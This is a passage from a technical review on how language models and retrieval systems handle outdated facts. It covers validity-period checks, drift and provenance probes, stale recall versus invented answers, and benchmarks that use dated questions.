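| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The gains were between 4.6 and 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. These figures cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including those the model might have got wrong without a document, so they aren't comparable with P. The gains may be small because the recency term barely separates documents of similar age. If the collection spans 30 years, a document that is three years newer scores only 0.05 higher on that term, and an older document offsets this if its similarity is 0.1 higher.

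The re-ranker also depends on correct dates. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to about 1 point worse. With incorrect dates, it never ranked the current document first.

Even with perfect dates, the newest document would not always be the right one. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around rules that change by amendment, where successive versions share most of their text. Its examples include students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation rules, and pass/fail grading that a university allowed only during the pandemic. A question about tuition fees in 2015 should be answered with the fees from that year. The date a document entered the database may also differ from the date its rules took effect.

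The shop could face the same problem if its 14-day limit covers only purchases made from January 1, 2026. The older 30-day limit would still apply to a customer who bought shoes on December 28 and asks about the policy on January 10.

Filtering documents by effective date did worse than ordinary keyword search in tests by Nam and colleagues. They scored each system from 0 to 1 on how close to the top of its first five results it placed the right documents. Keyword search scored 0.21, and the score fell to 0.17 when they removed every document whose effective period didn't fit the question. One likely reason is that a strict filter throws out the right document whenever the system misreads its dates.

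Their own method lowers a document's rank instead of removing it. The main part of the penalty depends on the date that the question refers to:

distance = 0 if that date falls within the document's valid period; otherwise, the time to the nearest end of the period

This method scored 0.28, and a filter that used the true dates scored 0.33, so more accurate dates would help further. A language model wrote the rules and questions in the test, and real regulations may be harder to date. The distance formula also adds almost no penalty on the day after a rule changes, because the old version is only one day outside its valid period, yet this is when people are most likely to confuse the two versions.

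Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with questions based on Wikipedia. Ordinary search found 50% of the facts needed for the answers. When they restricted the search to documents from within 180 days of the question's date, it found 0.2%. A document's age is a poor guide to whether its facts are still valid, since a page from 2018 may state something that remained true until 2022. Their own index, which filters facts by the period in which each was valid, found 34% of what was needed. It also raised the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the question's date from 84% to 93%. But it found about a third fewer of the needed facts than ordinary search did, so the paper's description of this as a gain without loss of recall doesn't match its own figures.

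### What a better check needs

A groundedness check can cover outdated sources if it also tests whether each source applied. For a reference date T, a claim should pass only if there is a document d such that

- d supports the claim,
- start(d) ≤ T < end(d), and
- no document in force at T had replaced d on this point.

Existing checks test only the first condition. Testing the second requires the dates when the document's rules started and stopped applying, and testing the third requires a record of which documents replace which.

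End dates are the hardest to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues' system got 87% of start dates right to within 30 days, but it detected only 67% of end dates. When it did detect one, it was right 96% of the time. The low detection rate is understandable, because the people who write a guideline rarely know when a later committee will replace it. The end date usually appears in a different document, if it is recorded at all.

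*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that handles outdated statements mainly by linking each new statement to the older one it replaces, since most texts seldom give dates. It records a valid period only when the text gives one, and discards vague expressions such as "later" because a wrong date is worse than none. It treats a fact without a stated period as always valid. That default keeps undated facts available to a search program, but it would be risky when checking whether an answer is out of date, because any undated old document with no link to a replacement would pass. It would be safer for the check to return "unknown" for such documents.

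Links also help when the replacement uses different words from the original. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a security engineer who asks whether a flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The notice that disclosed the flaw closely matches the question and says that no fix is available. A release note announced the fix two months later, but it ranked 420th of about 2,300 documents for similarity to the question. An answer of "still unpatched" would agree with the notice and pass a groundedness check.

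Bacellar then tested 159 real pairs of security notices and release notes from GitHub. No release note contained the identifier of the flaw it fixed. A standard keyword search put the right release note in its first five results for 64% of the questions. The larger of two programs that compare meanings did so for only 7%, apparently because it was better at matching questions about flaws with notices about flaws. Looking up the package and the flaw in an index found the release note every time, though the questions followed a fixed template that made both easy to extract.

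Bacellar's rule is that a search that returns a superseded document must also return one that replaces it. This requires a link between the two that records exactly what the new document replaces. Sorting by date isn't enough, because a later release note for the same package may describe a fix for a different flaw.

Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, point out that in a regulated business such as banking, a grounded answer can still rest on an outdated source. They include a "freshness" check in AuditKIT, a software library for evaluating AI systems. The check uses a versioned snapshot of the document collection, a list of the documents the system retrieved, and the date of the decision to test whether any retrieved document had been superseded by that date. It needs no language model, and AuditKIT reports the result separately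 from groundedness. If the necessary information is missing, the result is "unknown" instead of a pass or a fail.

It is important for auditors to check an answer against the rules in force on the date of the decision. Suppose a bank relied on an answer about its lending limit to approve a loan in March, the limit changed in April, and an auditor reviews the case in June. The answer would look outdated under the June rules, although it was correct when the bank used it.

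Arora and colleagues illustrate their library with seven case studies, but none tests the freshness check, so there is no evidence yet of how many outdated answers it would catch. The check also depends on someone keeping the collection up to date. If a regulator has replaced a rule and the bank hasn't recorded the change, the snapshot still lists the old rule as current, and an answer based on that rule passes both the groundedness and freshness checks.

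## Signals that a fact has changed or that an answer was once true

If agreement between samples can't expose an outdated answer, a system needs another reason to look the answer up, such as an estimate that the fact has probably changed since the model's training. That estimate doesn't show whether a wrong answer was ever right. Suppose that three years after a model's training data ended, a user asks who coaches an obscure football club. The coach has probably changed, but the model's wrong answer could be a former coach or an invented name.

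### Estimating change from a fact's history

The simplest estimate needs no access to the model. Elbadry and colleagues compute it from a dated history that stops at the training cutoff:

s = 1 − exp(−r · (t − cutoff))

Here r is the number of past changes per year, and t is the date the question is about. The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, so the chance of no change is exp(−r) over one year and exp(−2r) over two. The chance of at least one change is s.

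A club that changed coach four times in ten years has a yearly change rate r of 0.4, so the probability s that its coach has changed is 0.55 two years after the cutoff. For the owner of a company that changed hands once in twenty years, r is 0.05 and s is 0.10 over the same period. A system that can run only one search should check the coach.

Even a system with a sound estimate will miss some changes. The papacy changed hands seven times in the hundred years before Francis died, which gives an r of 0.07. For a model whose data ended in May 2024, s would also have been about 0.07 when the journalists asked their question a year later. A system that looked up only the facts most likely to have changed would not have checked the answer "Francis".

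On questions about years after the cutoff, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.709, well above the consistency and confidence methods. This figure covers the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. For the rest, r is 0, so s is 0 at every date and the formula can't rank them. A practical version could start from the average rate for similar roles instead of treating such facts as permanent.

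Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict how long a statement would stay true. The training examples came from dated Wikidata histories and news articles, so the model could also make predictions for facts whose history was not in its training data. Its prediction was within three years of the true duration for 65% of a set of facts taken from real search queries.

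They used the prediction to lower a question-answering system's confidence as time passed:

new confidence = old confidence × chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time elapsed

If a system is 80% confident in an answer and the fact has a 30% chance of lasting three years, its adjusted confidence after three years is 24%. In a test of 2018 systems on questions about 2021, about half of the answers had changed. For one system, this adjustment reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones stayed at 0.77. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer reduced the gap to 0.18, so almost two thirds of the gain came from lower confidence overall rather than from identifying which facts had changed.

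The wording of a question can also suggest whether its answer will change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a classifier to predict this from the question alone. It scored 0.91 on a measure where guessing scores 0.64. But such a classifier doesn't account for elapsed time, so it would flag "Who is the pope?" as readily the day after a papal election as ten years later.

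### The drift probe

Elbadry and colleagues' drift probe applies the linear formula described earlier to the model's activations at one layer, at the first meaningful token of the answer. It is trained to predict whether the fact has changed since the cutoff, not whether the answer is right.

The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the layer using only the training facts.

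Most questions about changed facts concern recent years, so the probe could do well largely by detecting a year such as 2025 in the prompt. When the researchers included every year, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. When they trained and tested the probe only on years after each model's cutoff, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, which is a better measure of what the probe can do.

Even this restriction may leave part of the shortcut in place. According to the paper's appendix, a question counts as drifted if the holder took up the role after the cutoff. Suppose a model's data ended in 2022 and a club replaced its coach at the end of 2024. Under that rule, a question about 2023 seems to count as unchanged and one about 2025 as changed, so later years would still be more likely to carry the "changed" label. A baseline that used nothing but the year would show how much this matters,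 but the paper doesn't report one. The year is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the change-rate formula also uses the elapsed time and does much worse:

| Role | AUROC of the change rate | AUROC of the drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All four together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

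These figures cover facts with at least one earlier change. On facts with none, the probe scored 0.777.

The probe also works on kinds of facts it wasn't trained on. Elbadry and colleagues extended the dataset to 18 relations, including titles and corporate structure, then trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. AUROC averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the six models. A probe trained on only the original four relations averaged 0.79 on the 14 new ones.

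### How a model could anticipate a change

A probe's score for whether a fact has changed since training is a forecast. An event after training, such as a resignation, leaves no trace in the model's weights, so no probe can find it in the activations. A probe can only pick up something in the training data that tends to come before a change.

Elbadry and colleagues rule out two simpler explanations. One is that the probe reacts to old names. Stale-recall answers and anachronisms both name someone who left before the cutoff, though only the stale-recall answers concern facts that have changed since. If the probe were reacting to old names, it should give both similar scores. But in all six models, the average score was positive for stale-recall answers and negative for anachronisms.

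The drift probe might instead measure uncertainty or error. The researchers trained separate probes for correctness and uncertainty and found that the drift probe's weights were almost perpendicular to those of both other probes. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular. In a stronger test, the researchers removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

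The probe might still be detecting any of several things. One is how often facts of this kind tend to change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) showed that a linear probe can separate changeable facts, such as a person's employer, from fixed ones, such as their birthplace. That probe was right 74% to 89% of the time on relations absent from its training, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the wording of the questions.

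The drift probe must make a finer distinction, because all four of its original roles change often. It outperformed the change rate within each role, so it does more than recognize the role or reproduce the recorded number of changes. But that number is a crude measure of turnover. A club may have changed coach only twice in ten years by luck, and a model trained on text about the owner's impatience might predict turnover better than the count does. The results don't rule out that the probe relies on such a forecast.

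Length of tenure may also explain part of the probe's lead over the change-rate formula, which treats a governor in the last months of a final term like one who has just taken office. Elbadry and colleagues didn't test a formula that included how long the current holder had served and when the term was due to end, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The training data may even include advance notice of the change. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 is asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. The state doesn't allow governors a third consecutive term, and by the model's cutoff in September 2022 the campaign to succeed Tom Wolf was well under way. The model could have learned that Wolf would leave in January 2023 without any data from that year. Scoring the probe separately on scheduled departures and on unexpected ones, such as deaths and sackings, would show how much it depends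 on advance notice.

One result fits this explanation. The researchers counted how often the holders of each role appear near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, an open text collection. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. However, a model that has read more about a club also has more evidence of its turnover and its coach's tenure, so the result doesn't show that announcements in particular explain the difference.

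A less interesting possibility is that some training data are newer than the stated cutoff. For instance, Meta states that Llama 2's main training data end in September 2022 but some of its fine-tuning data run to July 2023. The probe could then be detecting a few changes that were described in the model's training data.

To address this problem, Elbadry and colleagues discarded training facts whose label would change if the cutoff were wrong by up to a year. In the 18-relation dataset, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. But the test facts stayed the same, so they could still include changes from the first months after the cutoff. Testing the probe only on changes more than a year after the cutoff would be more informative.

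A model's encoding of the current year could help with any of these forecasts. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next verb was in the past tense. For 13 models, the year at which the past tense stopped being the more likely choice was, on average, within about ten months of the training cutoff. So a model may treat 2026 as the future, which would lower the probability it assigns to a long-serving coach still being in the job. When the prompt stated a different current year, the models usually repeated that year, but the year implied by their verb tenses hardly changed. A date in the prompt may therefore have little effect on the signals a probe reads.

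### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the drift signal depends on what each model learned, not just on the question. They tested facts that changed between two models' training cutoffs. If a company changed owner in 2023, the fact has drifted for Llama-2, whose data end in 2022, but not for Qwen-2.5, whose data end in 2024. They gave both models the same question and scored each model with its own drift probe. Across pairs of models, the one with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. Because both models got the same question, they conclude that the question alone can't explain the difference.

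But the probes differed. Suppose two models had identical activations and differed only in their stated cutoffs, 2022 and 2024. A fact that changed in 2023 would be labeled as drifted in the first probe's training data but not in the second's. The probes could then give the fact different scores even though the models' activations were the same.

This problem is worse if the comparison used facts from the probes' training sets, because a probe can memorize those labels. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen-2.5 used 985 questions. There are 1,994 questions about years after Llama-2's cutoff and 1,136 about years after Qwen-2.5's, so a test set with a fifth of the facts would contain only about 400 of the first group or 230 of the second. Most of the 985 questions therefore seem to come from outside the test sets, unless the researchers trained several probes so that each scored only unfamiliar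 facts. They did this in some other experiments but don't say so here. The relevant appendix shows that the result holds without Llama-2, which is in many of the pairs, but doesn't address this concern.

The scores also have no common scale. Stale-recall answers averaged 4.1 on Llama-2's probe but 1.0 on Qwen-2.5's, so a higher score on one probe than on another does not necessarily mean a higher chance of change.

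A better test would be to train a second probe on Qwen-2.5's activations to predict Llama-2's labels. If it predicted those labels as well as Llama-2's own probe on facts that neither probe had seen, the signal would not be specific to what Llama-2 learned. Until someone runs a test like this, the comparison only weakly supports the claim.

### Choosing which answers to look up

A forecast can be useful wherever it comes from. In Elbadry and colleagues' simulation with lookups for only 20% of the questions, the drift probe found more outdated facts than the other ranking methods:

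| Ranking method | Share of outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Change rate | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The correctness probe used the same activations and training method, so the drift probe did better because it learned to predict change. Of the few facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the drift probe found 48% and entropy found 44%, so most of the drift probe's advantage over entropy depends on facts that had changed before.

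The paper also reports accuracy after the lookups: 76.5% with the drift probe, 73.0% with entropy and 71.7% with random choice. These numbers are hard to square with the rest of the paper. Since every lookup returned the right answer, 71.7% with random choice implies that about 65% of the models' own answers were right:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.65 ≈ 0.72

Yet only 7% to 22% of all answers are in the stable-correct category, and the other categories have too few correct answers to account for the accuracy figures. Those figures may come from a narrower set of questions or a more lenient standard. The ranking in the table is more useful than the figures, though a real search would sometimes fail to find the current answer.

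In the simulation that excluded invented names, the drift probe found 66% of the outdated answers, while the best other method found 34%. The drift probe's results ranged from 54% for Llama-3.1 to 84% for Qwen-2.5, which had very few outdated answers.

The drift probe needs access to a model's activations and hundreds of facts with known histories for training. Someone who uses a commercial assistant can apply only methods such as the change rate, which found 14 percentage points fewer of the outdated facts. The change rate also requires a dated history of the fact. If that history is up to date, the system can simply read the current answer from it. The change rate is more useful when the available history is old or can supply typical rates for a whole class of facts.

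### Telling a former answer from an invented one

When a fact has drifted, a model's wrong answer can be stale recall, which names someone who had left before the cutoff, or a confabulation, which matches nobody on record. Elbadry and colleagues trained another probe, which they call a provenance probe, to separate the two. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the six models and averaged 0.96.

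The samples behind these figures are small. Qwen-2.5 gave 18 stale-recall answers and Gemma-2-2B gave 41. With a fifth of the facts held out for testing, that leaves about four test examples for Qwen-2.5 and eight for Gemma-2-2B. One different answer could noticeably change the Qwen-2.5 result, which has a margin of error of ±0.11. The results for Llama-2 (0.97) and Llama-3.1 (0.99) are better evidence because they rest on more cases.

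The probe was also neither trained nor tested on the most common case, obsolete-current answers, which name the holder at the model's cutoff. It might do well on them, since a model's training data usually includes a lot about that holder, but nobody has checked.

Another weakness is that the two groups may differ in how well known their subjects are. A model is more likely to recall a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain, and more likely to invent one for a smaller club such as NK Lokomotiva. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes some internal features that are active almost only for names a model recognizes, and others that are active almost only for names it doesn't. Artificially increasing a "known" feature made a model more likely to invent facts about an athlete who doesn't exist. A provenance probe could score well by reading such a feature, without any information about whether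 the answer was once true. Comparing former and invented answers about equally famous clubs would test this.

In practice, the probe applies only after another check has found that the fact changed and the answer is wrong. If a system can then search for the current answer, it should do so whether the wrong answer is outdated or invented. The distinction matters most when no newer source is available. A former coach's name is still useful if the system says it may be out of date, but the system should leave out an invented name.

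### Recall and invention inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model produces outdated answers differently from invented ones, since outdated answers seem to come from memory and invented ones from a gap in it. They used direct logit attribution, which splits an output token's score into the contributions of different parts of the model. They measured the contribution of each layer's MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each position separately, and compared the average pattern for outdated answers with that for invented ones.

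The correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.82 to 0.997, and within each model both peaked at the same layer (layer 29 in Llama-2, for example). The researchers conclude that the difference between outdated and fabricated answers exists in the activations but barely shows in the output.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. A correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their sizes, so one kind of answer could have twice as much support as the other at every layer. Correct answers might also produce the same shape, and then the similarity would only show how these models write names. The paper also reports that stale-recall answers had lower entropy than confabulations, so some of the difference reaches the output.

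Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a clearer contrast by dividing wrong answers differently. They blocked information from passing from the subject of a question to the position where the model writes its answer, then measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise, they called it unassociated. One example of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name.

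Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. The table shows how well three detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | AUROC on associated errors | AUROC on unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |

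Outdated answers probably belong mostly with the associated errors, because a model that repeats a former owner's name has learned to connect that name with the company. This would explain why detectors trained to recognize errors do so poorly on outdated answers. It also suggests that the provenance probe may score high because it separates answers that rely on memory from answers that don't, rather than answers that were once true from answers that never were.

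The answer "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace relies on a learned association, as "Toshiba" probably does for Dynabook, but it was never true. If the provenance probe detects recall, it should classify both as former answers. Elbadry and colleagues' test contains few obvious errors like "Chicago", though the answer about Bilić may be one. Testing the probe on associated errors that were never true would show what it measures.

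In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) give further evidence that recall is visible in the activations. They trained a model to memorize a five-digit code for each of 1,600 made-up identifiers, then asked it about identifiers it had never seen. The model often invented a code with high confidence. The distance between its activations and those of the nearest memorized code separated recall from invention much better than entropy did. But this distance shows only whether the model memorized the code, so if the correct code had changed after training, the old one would still count as recall.

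A model can also store several former answers to the same question. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" (Real Madrid) and the same prompt for 2020 (Juventus). They copied the activations at the player's name from one year's prompt into the other's. This raised the score of the copied year's team and lowered the score of the other year's team, while the scores of the player's remaining teams changed little. So the year in the prompt helps the model choose among stored answers. The experiment used only questions about 2010 to 2020 that the model answered correctly, and it doesn't show what a model does with a year beyond its training data.

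Elbadry and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that affects the choice between holders. When they added it to stale-recall cases, the outdated name's score fell in all five models tested. In Llama-2, the outdated name lost 3.5 logits, while the current name gained 0.03. Removing the direction changed none of Llama-2's 300 test answers, so the model doesn't seem to depend on it. The direction is almost unrelated to the one the drift probe reads. There is still no evidence that a model uses the drift signal when it answers, even if a probe can read it.

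### When a model learned a fact

Activations may also carry information about the order in which a model learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. Each set covered different famous people, with their names replaced by random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. A linear probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe hadn't trained on.

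The model's activations still carried information about training order after 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, when the probe was correct about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, its names moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, so the signal reflects the latest exposure more than the first. Balancing the examples for the model's confidence and the size of its activations weakened the signal only slightly.

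The order in which a model learned facts doesn't reliably show which ones are out of date, because it can differ from the order in which they were true. Developers usually shuffle the main training data, so a model may be trained on a 2015 article about Dynabook's owner after one from 2021. If training order were the only clue, Toshiba would then look like the newer answer.

The signal was also much weaker for individual facts. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues included the same people in two training stages but asked different questions about them in each, a probe identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time. Even that signal disappeared after mixed training. Dating a company's successive owners requires a signal for individual facts, because the same company appears throughout the training data and only its owner changes.

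## Testing models with dated questions

A tester can find out what kinds of error a model makes by asking it questions and comparing its replies with a record of past answers. In the basic version of this test, the model gets no web search or documents, so its replies show what it learned in training.

### Scoring against a full history

Suppose one question is "What is the standard rate of VAT in the United Kingdom?" (VAT is a sales tax.) The latest entries in the record are 17.5% from 1991 to 2008, 15% until the end of 2009, 17.5% again until early January 2011, and 20% since then. The tester adds answers that are right under other conditions a user might have meant, such as Ireland's rate of 23%, and fixes a reference date. For January 1, 2025, the labels are:

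| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| 20% | Current |
| 17.5% | Formerly correct |
| 23% | Correct under another condition |
| 30% | Never correct |
| "I don't know" | Declined |

An ordinary accuracy score counts only the first row. Here are the invented results of two models on 100 such questions:

| Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 60 |
| Formerly correct | 30 | 4 |
| Correct under another condition | 4 | 6 |
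| Never correct | 4 | 28 |
| Declined | 2 | 2 |

Both models are 60% accurate. Model A mostly needs newer information, and a search that always found the current answer could fix 30 of its errors. Model B makes things up, so it also needs to decline to answer more often when a search finds nothing.

The tester needs a rule for scoring replies that give two answers, such as "17.5%, though it later rose to 20%". For questions about a past date, the tester also needs a label for answers that became correct only after that date. The test should include facts that could have changed but didn't. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a model does badly because the facts changed or because it knows little about the subject.

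Questions should also involve as little calculation as possible. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, generate questions automatically from facts with start and end dates. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 correctly recalled that the cartoon *Ben 10* ran from 2005 to 2008, but then made a reasoning error and placed those dates between 2001 and 2003. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, asked who would hold a position a certain time after a given date. GPT-4o got 45% right when the interval was in days and 60% when it was in years.

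### From TimeQA to tests that score old answers

Early sets of dated questions measured only whether an answer was right. Each question in TimeQA, a 2021 dataset that matched Wikidata histories with text, is about a fact at a stated time. In 2022, researchers used StreamingQA, which covers fourteen years of dated news, to compare models with and without access to documents (*Time Present and Time Past*, 2026). Researchers regularly update the questions in RealTime QA and FreshQA to keep them current. FreshQA has 600 questions written by people, and researchers also use it to test models with search.

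*Carpe Diem* (2023) introduced EvolvingQA, which is based on edits to Wikipedia. Phan and Nguyen (2026) report in *ViAdminShift* that EvolvingQA scores both the old and new answers for each edited fact and includes unchanged facts for comparison. But a language model wrote the questions, and *Carpe Diem* used EvolvingQA to study how to update a small model's weights, not how assistants answer users.

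### Stating the date or leaving it out

If a model gives an old answer to a question with no date but the current one when the question states a date, it has learned of the change but doesn't use it by default. If it gives the old answer both times, it may never have learned of the change.

Phan and Nguyen tested this on a change that affected thousands of facts. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Official tables list the old and new units, so the researchers could write 7,995 questions with exact answers. For most questions, they stored both the old and new answers. One question is which province the commune of Hòa Hiệp is in. The old answer is Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, and the new one is Ho Chi Minh City, which now includes that province.

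The researchers put a smaller set of questions to 67 models in three forms: with no date, with "as of" and a recent month, and with a mention of the 2025 reform. They counted a model as having information about the reform if it named the new province for at least half of the affected communes when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold. On the undated questions, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for no more than 11% of the communes. GPT-6 was among these 14, although it could name the new province for every abolished province when asked about the provinces themselves.

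Adding only a date to the question greatly improved the answers of most of the 20 models, and six then got every answer right. Others improved less, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which was right 20% of the time with a date and 78% when the question mentioned the reform. When Phan and Nguyen left the old province out of the question, 19 of the 20 models still named only the new province for at most 11% of communes, so the models hadn't just copied the old name from the prompt.

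The scoring rule greatly affects the results. Claude Fable 5.1 named only the new province in 2% of its replies to undated questions. In 70%, it gave the old province and added that the area had since changed. A strict score counts these replies as failures, although the user gets the current answer. Overall, 86% of Fable 5.1's replies mentioned the new province. Only 14% gave the old province with no sign that it was outdated, compared with all of GPT-5.5's replies.

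The position of the date also mattered. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Phan and Nguyen tried this with questions that left out the old province. With reasoning turned on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70% to 78% of replies. When the question itself began with "as of" and the date, neither model did so. A test that states the date only in the system prompt could therefore lead researchers to think a model lacks information it has.

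Mentioning the change in the question can cause the opposite mistake. MiniMax-M3 never named the right new province without help. It did so no more than 8% of the time when the question gave only a date, but 43% of the time when the question mentioned the reform. The researchers think it guessed a plausible neighbor once the question mentioned that provinces had merged. When the question gave a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 also sometimes placed communes that had stayed in their province in a neighboring one, which lowered their accuracy on those communes by 18 to 21 percentage points.

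A question that names an abolished district could be read as a question about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about communes by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of replies, so their answers with the old province seem to depend on the question's old wording. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

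Results differ across other studies on how much a date helps. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, examined 8,746 changes of office holder in four small models that hadn't been trained as assistants. They looked for cases in which the model gave the old name a higher probability without a date but the new name a higher probability with one. These made up 4% to 10% of the changes for which a model could produce the new name at all. A short prompt with a date recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases. Because the researchers had selected cases in which a date helps, this result doesn't show that a date would correct most outdated answers.

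In contrast, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues found in *When Facts Change* (2025) that adding the current date generally didn't help. They tested older models on more obscure facts, such as the limits of cloud computing services. In programming, *LibEvoBench* (2026) reports no gain from stating the library version.

### Asking about a past year

A model might give the current answer to every question, whatever year the question is about. Asking about both a past year and the present exposes this.

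Zhu and colleagues gave 15 models questions about countries, companies, athletes and organizations, each with a date between the start and end of one holder's term. They took the histories from Wikidata, corrected them with other sources and brought them up to December 31, 2024. For four models, they also divided the wrong answers into those that match another entry in the history and those that match none:

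| Model | Right for the date asked | Right for another date | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67% | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 48% | 28% | 25% |

For each model, slightly more than half of the wrong answers were correct for another date. Some of these were too new and others too old, because the questions were about the past. The last column may include some correct answers, because the grading required an exact match.

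Thirteen of the 15 models also did better when the question gave the full term in office, such as "from 1 September 1997 to 23 August 2011", than when it gave one day within it. The exact start and end dates are extra clues to who held the post.

Zhu and colleagues also asked questions that have no answer for the given date, such as who will be president in 2050. GPT-4o replied "Unknown" to 99% of the questions about the future, but Llama-3-8B did so for only 2%. A model that names today's president for 2050 is carrying learned facts forward indefinitely, so its answer about the present is less trustworthy too.

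Phan and Nguyen's test includes a similar comparison for recent models. When the question began with "as of January 2025", a date before the Vietnamese reform, the old province was the right answer. Nine of 11 models gave only that province in 88% to 100% of replies, but GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so in less than half, and some of their answers were too new for the date.

### Changes before and after the cutoff

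A better prompt might fix an outdated answer if the fact changed before the model's training cutoff, but if the fact changed later, the model needs a newer source. Scoring the two groups separately shows how many outdated answers fall into each.

Nakshatri and colleagues built their test, evolveQA, around changes that happened before a model's cutoff. They collected dated announcements from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and reports of disease outbreaks from the World Health Organization. Before writing each model's answer key, they discarded every document published after that model's stated cutoff. A model with a cutoff in August 2023 got 717 questions, while one with a cutoff a year later got 922. A reply counted as current if it gave the latest answer the model could have seen.

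The 12 models gave outdated answers to between 23% and 54% of the open questions. They also did worse on facts that had changed than on a comparison set of facts that hadn't. For example, GPT-5-mini got 30% right on changed facts about Amazon's services and 55% on unchanged ones.

Nakshatri and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered with outdated information and asked them again as multiple-choice questions. The model chose the current answer in 32% to 45% of cases, depending on the subject. They conclude that models often hold the newer fact but fail to recall it. Some of these correct choices must have been lucky guesses, though, since picking at random among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time.

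Some of the "outdated" replies may also still be true. One question asks how an Amazon search service gets information about its users. Amazon had added new methods without removing the old ones, so a reply that lists only an old method is incomplete rather than outdated. A test should leave out such questions or score them separately.

Asking models with different cutoffs the same question is another way to test whether missing information explains an error. Phan and Nguyen did this with 13 Claude models. The four oldest hardly ever named the new Vietnamese provinces, even when the question mentioned the reform. The nine newer models had learned about the reform from newer training data, but seven of them still gave the new province alone in at most 10% of replies to undated questions.

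### Effective cutoffs

All these comparisons depend on knowing when a model's knowledge ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source matches. They estimated it by testing models on successive versions of the source, which doesn't require access to the training data, and found that effective cutoffs often differ drastically from stated ones.

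A model can have several effective cutoffs. If its training data end in June 2026 but contain a copy of Wikipedia from early 2025, its knowledge of Wikipedia is more than a year older than its stated cutoff.

Later work supports the view that models know gradually less about periods closer to their cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) grouped questions by the year of the current medical guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models, which also did worse on recent medical changes than on old ones, and the gap was significant for 10 of them. Both studies used different questions for different periods, so the newer questions may also have been harder.

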